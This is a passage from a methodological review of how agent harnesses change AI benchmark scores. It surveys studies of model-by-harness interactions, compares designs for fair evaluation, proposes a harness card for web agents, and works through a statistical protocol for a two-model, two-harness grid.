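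The rule for timeouts also affects the comparison. The software stopped any agent still running after 20 minutes, and the grader tested whatever patch existed at that point. Of the 81 graded runs that hit the limit, 22 passed. With Claude, 32 of 160 runs in the neutral harness hit the limit, and 11 of those passed. Only one run in the native harness hit it. If timeouts counted as failures, as one of the planning documents had specified, the neutral harness's success rate would fall from 50 to about 43 percent, and the native harness would lead by about 6 points.

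### Large effects and reversals in other studies

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking reversal. It covers 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, with one counted run per task. The table shows how many tasks two of the models solved, out of 63 from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | +5 |
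| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | −8 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | −11 |
| PI | 19 | 38 | −19 |

Liu and Han's reruns give a rough estimate of chance variation. If 13 percent of 63 tasks change outcome between runs, that is about eight tasks, and the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of √8.2, or 2.9 tasks. GPT's 19-task lead in PI is more than six times that, and Claude's 5-task lead in OpenHands is 1.7 times. The harness clearly changes the gap between these models, but Claude's lead in OpenHands could be due to chance.

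The other two benchmarks support the interaction. Claude's score relative to GPT's was higher in OpenHands than in PI, by 11.4 points on one benchmark and 7.5 points on the other.

Li and colleagues trace some harness effects to single settings. PI does not limit how long a command may run, and 34 of its runs ended on a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra avoids some of these hangs by setting its own time limit on more than half of its commands in PI. In one image-editing task, Kimi K3 made the same mistake in two harnesses and left the program waiting for input. PI waited until the whole run timed out, while openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported the timeout, after which Kimi found the error and passed.

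Kimi had a different problem in OpenHands, which ends a run after repeated identical failures. OpenHands ended 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them Kimi had kept sending an edit command without the required text. Kimi's best harness on all three benchmarks was openJiuwen. Native harnesses had no consistent advantage here either. Claude Code was Claude's best harness on two of the three benchmarks, and Codex was never GPT's best.

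Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, studied tasks closer to web browsing. The GAIA benchmark's questions require an agent to search the web, read files and reason in several steps. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and ran five models in three harnesses, with three attempts per question. One harness alternates between reasoning and acting, another writes a plan and then carries it out, and the third divides the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer.

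On the harder questions, the gap between a model's best and worst harness ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.7's gap was 14 points when failed runs counted as wrong answers, but 28 when Starace left out runs affected by a software defect. The defect mainly affected the two harnesses that use plans and hid part of their advantage. The simple harness had different web tools from the other two, so the gap does not show that planning itself helped.

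Opus gained more from the planning harnesses than the cheaper Claude models did on the harder questions, which did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison of ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks, and found that models with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses.

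For nine of the ten models, the best and worst harness were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Each combination ran once, so some of the smaller gaps may be chance.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether the interaction between model and harness can guide the choice of harness. They used some of the tasks to pick the best harness for each model, then compared these choices with a single shared harness on the remaining tasks. Picking a harness for each model changed the average score, which includes partial credit, by no more than 0.14 points and raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points.

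The harness may also affect whether an agent follows rules. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) ran four models in five harnesses on 156 cases in a simulated bank. One Qwen model ranked first of the four models, handling 93.6 percent of the cases correctly, when a second copy of it reviewed its actions. It ranked last, with 82.1 percent, when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in the prompt.

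The 11.5-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but the evidence for a change in rank is weaker. Qwen ranks first by a single case, 146 to 145, and the intervals of neighbouring models overlap. The test for an interaction across all models gave p = 0.07. Huyut therefore treats the rankings as a warning about tests with one harness. No harness fixed the most common errors, which came from counting days, for example to decide whether a customer was still within the 14-day period for cancelling a loan.

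### Why the results differ

The table compares the studies by the gap between the best and worst harness for a single model. If a study has several sets of tasks, its row uses one.

| Study | Models × harnesses | Tasks | Runs per task | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arjmandi | 2 × 2 | 80 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 642 | 1 | 0.9–7.5 |
| Liu and Han | 4 × 3 | 445 | 1–2 | 1.8–9.2 |
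| Huyut | 4 × 5 | 156 | 1 | 1.9–11.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 100 | 2 | 8.5–13.0 |
| Starace | 5 × 3 | 86 | 3 | 6–20 |
| Li and colleagues | 5 × 4 | 63 | 1 | 6.3–27.0 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 3 × 2 | 500 | 10 | 1.2–28.4 |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 × 7 | 274 | 1 | 5.0–39.2 |

These gaps are not directly comparable, because the gap between the best and worst harness tends to grow with the number of harnesses and shrink with the number of tasks. Since this gap can never be negative, chance alone makes it positive. Even so, the differences are too large for chance to explain them all.

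Most of the dispute about whether the harness matters more than the model is explained by how close the compared models are. Zhang and colleagues' ratio of HV to MV is 7.80 in their own grid. The same calculation on the SWE-Bench Pro V2 table gives 0.22, because Inkling is well behind the other two models. Without Inkling the ratio is about 0.8, and most of the remaining differences are small enough to be chance. The ratio depends as much on which models the researchers chose as on the harnesses. It does not explain why the same model's score moves by 13 points in one study and by 2 in another.

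Zhang and colleagues' minimal harness lacks retries and checks that their full one has, while Liu and Han compared three finished products. This contrast could explain much of the gap between their results. But large differences in design don't always produce large differences in scores. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent have very different tools and prompts, yet their average scores were almost the same.

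Whether a harness lacks something the model needs on those tasks seems to matter more. In Lewis's experiment, the configuration that shortened old results and responded to stalled work solved far more tasks than the control when the context window was small. PI sets no time limit, which hurts models that do not set their own. Small models need more help of this kind. With a 2-billion-parameter model, *Mingbird* reports a score of 0.821 in its own harness and 0.271 in the best of three others. The other three often stopped within two minutes without producing anything.

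A poor adapter between harness and benchmark can create a larger gap than any in the table, as the jump from 19.1 to 73.4 percent in Claw-SWE-Bench showed. It can also hide a real difference, as the software defect did for Claude Opus in Starace's study. Outliers such as Qwen's 25.9 in Goose are therefore suspect. Adapter faults are a less likely explanation for Zhang and colleagues' result, because all three of their harnesses used the same tasks, containers and grading.

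Accounting for variation between reruns weakens the evidence for many small reversals, including most or all of those in Zhang and colleagues' grid. Some harness effects remain, and the most thoroughly repeated result is one of the largest. Over ten runs at the usual temperature settings, Bjarnason and colleagues' two coding models had the following average success rates.

| Model | nano-agent (%) | R2E-Gym (%) |
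|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5 | 34.9 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4 | 34.4 |

Devstral-2 leads DeepSWE-preview by 32 points in one harness and by half a point in the other. The standard deviations between runs are only 1.0 to 1.5 points, so rerun noise cannot explain the change. DeepSWE-preview was trained in R2E-Gym but gained only 3 points there. Most of the change comes from Devstral-2 scoring much lower in one harness than in the other. The experiment was designed to measure randomness, so it does not identify the cause.

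Few other studies repeat their runs enough to separate harness effects from chance. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared three harnesses with mini-SWE-agent on 58 series of coding requests. Between 10 and 33 percent of the results changed with the harness, and GLM-5.3-Flash's score fell by 29.3 points in Codex. The 33 percent is well above Liu and Han's 13 percent for reruns, but *BOBA* ran each combination of model and harness only once, and its tasks may vary more from run to run.

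The same calculation supports the earlier reading of the two web reversals. If the outcomes of 13 percent of tasks changed between runs, the gap between two models would have a standard deviation of about 8 tasks on WebChoreArena and 6 on Online Mind2Web. Chance could easily explain Claude Sonnet 4's narrow lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on WebChoreArena, but not the reversal between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on Online Mind2Web, unless live websites produce considerably more variation than coding tasks.

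## Ways to make a comparison fair

The four main designs all use the same tasks and the same judge for every agent, but they differ in how much of the harness stays fixed. In the table, "agent loop" means the part of a harness that builds each prompt, calls the model and determines when to stop.

| Design | Also held fixed | What differs | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared harness | The whole harness | The model | Which model does better in this harness? |
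| Native harnesses | Nothing else | Model and harness together | Which finished agent is better? |
| Grid | The set of harnesses | Every model runs in every harness | Does the ranking of models depend on the harness? |
| Shared tools | The tools | The agent loop | Which loop makes the best use of these tools? |

### One harness for every model

The SWE-bench Bash Only leaderboard compares models by running each one in mini-SWE-agent with only a command line. The SWE-bench maintainers added it because their original leaderboard mixed simple agent loops with systems that make several attempts and review them.

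Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) is a good example of how to publish such results, because its September table lists the harness, cost, tokens and running time beside each score. In the mini-SWE-agent harness, Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0 percent of the tasks at $1.29 per task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96.4 percent at $0.10. The gap is only three tasks out of 500, so the cost difference is the more useful result.

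A shared harness may leave out features that some models need. The best-documented dispute over this involves ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The agent gets no instructions and has to discover the rules by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model kept only its past moves and some short notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI wrote a version that kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them (compaction). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model used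 about a sixth as many output tokens.

The official harness clearly lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score. It may also have produced the wrong ranking, but that is less certain because OpenAI did not run other companies' models with equivalent settings. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair. However, OpenAI and ARC Prize also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features available for Claude. If it had, the harness would have treated OpenAI's models and Claude unequally.

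ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is minimal and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features for managing context, such as retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, in percent, for one model at six reasoning settings.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
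|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

More reasoning helped a lot in the Standard harness, apart from the odd result at the lowest setting, but hardly helped in the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting, costing $17,332 at the maximum setting compared with $26,098 for the Standard harness.

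ARC Prize argues that the harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, which the foundation thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to handle. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Both results are useful as long as nobody compares a score from one harness with a score from the other. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes that mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent in the Standard harness, so the like-for-like improvement is to 62.7 percent, not 99.9.

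ARC Prize's *Results* page lists scores from both harnesses in one column. It gives GPT-5.6's Standard score, but lists GPT-6 at 99.95 percent, a level it reached only with the Provider Adapter. Among the November 2026 models, GPT-6.2 has 100 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 has 97.72 percent, but these scores are comparable only if both come from the same harness.

Even then, the 2.3-point gap would be weak evidence that GPT-6.2 is the better model. Two scores this close to 100 percent leave little room for a difference, and ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. The Provider Adapter also works differently for each company, so comparing scores obtained with it is closer to comparing native harnesses.

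Even a shared harness may need special code for some models. For example, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page mentions separate logic for providing tools to OpenAI models newer than GPT-5.1.

### Each model in its native harness

Terminal-Bench 3.0 ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where it solved 34.4 percent of the tasks, and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, where it solved 33.8 percent. Sol cost about 40 percent less. This comparison is useful to customers because they would probably buy the models in this form. It also avoids the complaint that a generic harness has disabled something important.

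Comparing models in their native harnesses, like any comparison of whole agents, cannot rank the models themselves. The label "native" also does not fit every entry. For example, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. A model whose developer has no harness must run in someone else's, which may not have been tuned for that model.

Scores from native harnesses mislead most when they are compared with scores from a shared harness. SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks from Scale AI, has a standard harness called SEAL. Zhang and colleagues, using a leaderboard compiled by the vendor Morph, report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent in SEAL and 55.4 percent in Claude Code. The six leading models all scored between 41.0 and 45.9 percent in SEAL. Comparing Claude's 55.4 percent with the other five models' SEAL scores would put it at least 9.5 points ahead of each of them, but in SEAL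 it led the weakest by less than 5 points.

The gap between the two kinds of score has since grown. According to Morph, in September 2026 the best standardized score on the public tasks was 61.5 percent (Meta's Muse Spark 1.1), and the best vendor-reported score was 89.9 percent (Claude Opus 5.5). These are different models, so the 28-point gap does not measure the effect of the harness. Scale's list is not fully uniform either, because its top three entries used mini-SWE-agent, according to a footnote.

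Ramp, a business-software company, ran models both in their native harnesses and in a generic one with only a command line. In the blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, micjm (2026) reanalysed the results and listed the three largest and three smallest losses. The table's index is a measure of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Index | Native (%) | Generic (%) | Change in points |
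|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4 | 42.6 | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4 | 60.6 | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4 | 55.4 | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6 | 57.8 | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4 | 73.0 | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8 | 71.2 | +3.4 |

Across all 13 models, those with a higher index tended to lose less in the generic harness (p = 0.051, R² = 0.304). micjm concludes from this that strong models probably don't need their own harness.

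The trend is plausible but not well established. The index accounts for only about 30 percent of the variation in the losses (R² = 0.304). GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index, yet Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. The two models at the top of the index are both Claude models, so some of the trend could reflect how Anthropic trains its models or how good Claude Code is.

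The ranking of two models may also depend on the harness. Terra leads Opus 5.5 by 2.6 points in the native harnesses and trails it by 10.6 in the generic one. All twelve percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 runs per score. If those runs covered 500 separate tasks, the 13.2-point shift would be about three times its standard error, although picking the pair from the two extremes of the list exaggerates the shift. Terra's native lead is less than one standard error, so the two models could be equally good in their native harnesses.

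### A grid of models and harnesses

A grid runs every model in every harness, so it can directly measure the interaction between model and harness. Zhang and colleagues require at least two models and two harnesses. Task order, execution environment, judge, model settings and stopping rules must stay the same. The harnesses must also differ in something likely to affect a long run, such as how they shorten the history or respond to errors, and not just in a minor detail like the wording of a greeting in the prompt.

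Besides the variance measures and the number of reversals, they recommend reporting a statistic called partial eta squared:

η² = interaction sum of squares / (interaction sum of squares + error sum of squares)

Here, the interaction sum of squares measures how far the scores depart from a simple sum of a model effect and a harness effect, and the error sum of squares measures the remaining variation. The statistic tends to be too high in small grids, so it should be reported with a confidence interval. It also doesn't show whether the models' ranking reversed. For a 2 × 2 grid, the change in one model's lead over the other between harnesses, in percentage points, is easier to interpret.

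Zhang and colleagues also want evaluators to record how agents recover from problems. Their recovery rate is the share of detected problems, such as a failed tool call, after which the agent makes progress again within 1, 3, 5 or 10 steps. The recovery rate could help explain why a model does better in one harness than another, though they did not measure it in their own experiment.

Testing every model in every harness is expensive. A grid of two models and two harnesses, with 200 tasks and three runs of each, takes 2,400 runs. At the average cost per task of the two Claude agents in the WebArena-Pro experiment, those runs would cost between $3,100 and $6,400. An evaluator with less money can run the 2 × 2 grid on a subset of the tasks, which would reveal a large interaction between model and harness but might miss a small one.

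The result also depends on which harnesses are in the grid. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has a good measure of how different two harnesses are, and disclosure alone may not stop a developer from picking a harness that favours its own model. Choosing the harnesses before seeing any results, and including at least one that neither model's developer made, would reduce this risk.

### Shared tools and a free choice of loop

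Some evaluators fix the tools and the judge but let each agent use its own loop. *Arena* (Milev and Kanagala, 2026) compares six agent frameworks this way: Claude Agent SDK, LangChain, LangGraph, AWS Strands, CrewAI and Google ADK. The work was presented at ACM CAIS and is sometimes called the CAIS Arena.

All six frameworks used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and connected to the same MCP tool server. A deterministic program scored the results on three increasingly complex scenarios, measuring correctness, consistency, cost, speed, the number of steps and the amount of code the developer had to write.

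The frameworks performed about equally well on simple tasks. On more complex ones, the traditional frameworks needed two to four times as much scenario-specific code but were not correct more often. Claude Agent SDK used the same general loop for every scenario and changed only the prompt.

Milev and Kanagala conclude that programming the steps by hand brings no measurable benefit over a general loop. They tested only one model, made by Anthropic, which also makes Claude Agent SDK. A weaker model might need the hand-written steps to stay on track. Three scenarios are also too few to rule out tasks on which such steps would help.

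A benchmark's developers can offer its tools through a standard interface such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* (2026), which tests agents on geographical and environmental tasks, offers its 16 tools through an MCP server, a wrapper of about 95 lines around the same tool code that the benchmark's own harness uses. Any agent that supports MCP can connect, and a program scores its tool calls. The shared interface removes much of the work of writing adapters and the errors that come with it.

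A model may still receive quite different inputs in different harnesses. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared harnesses on one software task. The table shows the results for GLM-5.2 using the tool server. GLM-5.2 completed the task every time in all four harnesses.

| Harness | Tool definitions | Tool calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 74 | 9 | 260,170 |
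| Codex | not given | 30 | 231,797 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 9 | 131,649 |
| Hermes | 7 | 12 | 45,875 |

Claude Code used almost six times as many tokens as Hermes with the same model and server. A likely reason is that Claude Code, like OpenCode, adds many of its own tools to those on the server. Success rates also varied, with OpenAI's Luna and Terra models completing the task in every Hermes and OpenCode run but in only 25 percent of their Codex runs. This difference may be peculiar to the one task tested, but it shows that the rest of the harness can affect results even when the server is the same.

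The design also excludes agents whose harness has no MCP client. Two of the seven harnesses, Pi and Tau, had none, so their runs with the tool server were void.

Harbor, a framework from the developers of Terminal-Bench, is more flexible because it standardizes the environment instead of the tools. A Harbor task consists of an instruction, a container in which the agent works and a test script. Harbor starts the container, runs the agent in it and then runs the test script to check the result. The agent may be a finished product such as Claude Code or Codex, which brings its own tools, or Harbor's own simple agent, Terminus 2. Evaluators can use Harbor for any of the other three designs, depending on which agents they run.

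Adapters, which convert existing benchmarks into Harbor's format, need checking. A faulty adapter caused the impossible GAIA2 tasks mentioned earlier. The Center for AI Safety also had to fix Harbor's SWE-bench Pro adapter. The center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes its uniform setup for all models.

For a web benchmark, a shared tool server could give every agent BrowserGym's clicks, typing and page descriptions. Any remaining difference would then come from the agent's loop, its prompt and any extra tools. The evaluator would have to decide whether to allow tools such as a shell, which can do far more than save steps.

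### Equal tuning effort

Developers usually improve a harness by reading failed runs and fixing what went wrong. If all those runs come from one model, the fixes suit that model. Zhang and colleagues cite a Terminal-Bench harness that the company LangChain tuned around one model. The changes raised that model's score from 52.8 to 66.5 percent, but another model did worse in the same harness.

If a harness was tuned for one model, running a second model in it with identical code is an unequal test. The evaluator could instead adjust the harness for each model, giving every model the same amount of tuning. However, readers would find it far harder to check that the tuning effort was equal than that the code was identical. An hour of tuning may also achieve more for a model the developer already knows well.

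Automated tuning makes it easier to measure how much effort goes into tuning a harness for each model. In Meta-Harness, a coding agent reads earlier versions of a harness, their scores and records of their runs, then proposes a revised version. An evaluator could allow 40 proposals per model, choose the best on a set of practice tasks, and test only that version on the evaluation tasks. The models would then have different harnesses tuned by the same procedure.

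Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, examined what this kind of tuning improves. They ran each task many times and compared pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, with pass@k, the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in k attempts. If tuning raises pass@1 but not pass@k, the agent has become more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

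On LawBench, where a model predicts the criminal charges in a case, tuning the harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's pass@1 by 25.1 points. With 64 attempts, however, the original harness solved 53 of the 100 tasks and the tuned one solved 56, gaining seven tasks and losing four. Most of the pass@1 gain, 21.0 points, came from the 49 tasks that both harnesses could solve.

The same experiment shows how unequal tuning can reverse a ranking. On single attempts, GPT-OSS-20B in its tuned harness beat the larger GPT-OSS-120B in the original harness by 16.1 points. With 64 attempts per task, the larger model led by 60 percent to 56.

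Tuning the harness can extend what an agent can do when it has to gather information. On one question about the producer of a film, the agent in the original harness kept using the question as its search query and never found the right article in 128 attempts. In the tuned harness, the agent searched for a name it had just discovered, found the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. A harness that improves searches could help a web agent in the same way.

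Tuning the harness helped less on hard tasks. On the hard questions of HotpotQA, which require facts from several articles, a model solved 70.7 percent within 128 attempts in the original harness, and 70.7 and 73.2 percent in two tuned ones. A larger model solved 78.1 percent in the original harness, but there were only 41 questions, so its advantage is two or three questions. On the hard tasks of AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, tuning helped more, raising the share solved from 82.5 percent to between 88.9 and 92.1 percent.

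A comparison of models should therefore report both how often each model succeeds on a single attempt and which tasks it solves at least once in several attempts. If model A beats model B on single attempts but both solve the same tasks at least once, B may only need a harness tuned for it. More tuning is less likely to close the gap if B never solves the tasks that A solves, though it sometimes can, as with the film question.

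Developers also need to keep practice tasks separate from test tasks. *Mingbird*'s developers built their harness for small models and compared it with three designed mainly for large ones. On the developers' own tasks, *Mingbird* averaged 0.886 and the best of the others averaged 0.631. A more convincing result comes from 18 tasks that played no part in the design. On those tasks, the score fell by 0.152 (95 percent interval 0.064 to 0.246) when the developers switched off most of the checks that stop a model from finishing too early.

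### A harness card for web agents

Zhang and colleagues propose that every benchmark score come with a harness card, a structured, seven-layer description of the harness. They wrote it for agents in general, so the fields below adapt it to web agents.

| Layer | What to state for a web agent |
|---|---|
| Execution | Browser and version, window size, live or self-hosted sites, resets between runs, limits on steps, time and cost, and what counts as a step |
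| Tools | Full action set, how the model identifies an element, actions allowed per step, error messages the model sees, and extra tools such as a shell |
| Context | Page format (accessibility tree, HTML or screenshot), rule for cutting long pages, history and notes kept, retained reasoning, and site tips |
| Scheduling | Retries for unreadable replies, relaunches after crashes, response to loops, and any helper agents |
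| Observability | Which prompts, replies, screenshots and errors the logs contain, and where readers can get them |
| Verification | Checks on actions or answers before the run ends, and who or what performs them |
| Governance | Sites the agent may visit, and whether it needs approval to send messages, buy things or delete data |

In this scheme, verification means the harness's own checks. For a web evaluation, the card must also list the judge, its version and the exact set of tasks. It should include the exact model version, temperature, reasoning setting and output limit, because these often change along with the harness. It should also record which models and tasks the developers used for tuning and roughly how much work they did.

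Links to the full prompt and code are more useful than a description, because "accessibility tree, cut to fit" could describe two harnesses that show the model very different parts of a long order history.

### A worked protocol for two models and two harnesses

Suppose a team wants to know whether model A or model B is the better web agent, and whether the answer depends on the harness. The team has two harnesses, GenericAgent on BrowserGym and its own custom harness. The protocol below is a 2 × 2 grid of models and harnesses, with 200 tasks and three runs of every combination.

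1. **Write down the plan.** Before any test runs, the team records the model versions, the 200 tasks, the number of runs and the main result it will report, which is the change in A's lead between the harnesses.
2. **Fix the judge and test the adapters.** Both harnesses send their answers to the same version of the judge. For the order task, a script submits "$84.20" through each harness, which must pass, and then a wrong total, which must fail. The team repeats this for every type of task.
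3. **Match the settings and budgets.** Each model has the same temperature, reasoning setting and output limit in both harnesses. Every run may use up to 30 browser actions, counted individually even if a harness combines several in one step, and has the same limits on time and cost.
4. **Match the retries.** Both harnesses allow one retry after an unreadable reply. The team relaunches a run only after a crash that the agent did not cause, and it resets the website first.
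5. **Tune equally, then stop.** Each of the four combinations gets five rounds of changes on the same 40 practice tasks. The team then freezes the code and fills in a harness card for each combination.
6. **Mix the runs.** The team alternates between the four combinations over the same days, so that a slow model service or a change to a website doesn't affect only one of them.
7. **Read some of the runs.** Two people check a random sample of successes and failures from every combination without knowing which model produced them. They look for judging errors and adapter faults.

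Each combination produces 600 runs. These invented results show how to analyse them.

| Combination | Success rate (%) | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in GenericAgent | 46 | $660 | $2.39 |
| B in GenericAgent | 41 | $540 | $2.20 |
| A in the custom harness | 50 | $900 | $3.00 |
| B in the custom harness | 54 | $1,200 | $3.70 |

Model A leads by 5 points in GenericAgent and trails by 4 in the custom harness. The interaction is 5 − (−4) = 9 points.

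To find the interval, the team first calculates the interaction for each task. Suppose that on the order task, A succeeds in all three GenericAgent runs and B in one. In the custom harness, A succeeds in two runs and B in three. The value for this task is

(3/3 − 1/3) − (2/3 − 3/3) = 1

The average over the 200 tasks is 0.09, or 9 points. If these values have a standard deviation of 0.45, the standard error is 0.45/√200, or 3.2 points, and the 95 percent interval runs from 2.8 to 15.2 points. The interval excludes zero, so the choice of harness changes the gap between the models. If several tasks come from the same template, the team should group them.

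The team then tests each lead separately. The intervals below are for a standard deviation of 0.35 in the task-by-task differences between A and B in each harness.

| Harness | Leader | Lead in points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | A | 5 | 0.1 to 9.9 |
| Custom | B | 4 | −0.9 to 8.9 |

The observed ranking reverses, but B's lead in the custom harness could be zero, so the evidence for a true reversal is incomplete. The team should report one observed reversal and say that only A's lead is statistically distinguishable from zero, and barely so.

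A comparison should also report how many tasks each combination solved at least once in three runs. If A and B solve nearly the same tasks in GenericAgent, A leads there mostly because it is more reliable, and more tuning might help B catch up.

Three runs per task reduce the effect of chance, but more tasks would help even more. If 13 percent of tasks change outcome between reruns, as in Liu and Han's coding experiment, a single run of these 200 tasks would give a standard error of about 4.3 points. Running 600 similar tasks once each would take as many runs as the full protocol and reduce the standard error to 2.5 points. But single runs wouldn't show how reliable the agent is on each task, so repeated runs are still worthwhile, especially on a benchmark with few tasks.

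B in the custom harness has the highest success rate, but each success costs 68 percent more than it does in GenericAgent. A company might pay that for the extra 13 points if every failure is expensive, but might prefer GenericAgent if its tasks are cheap and easy to repeat.
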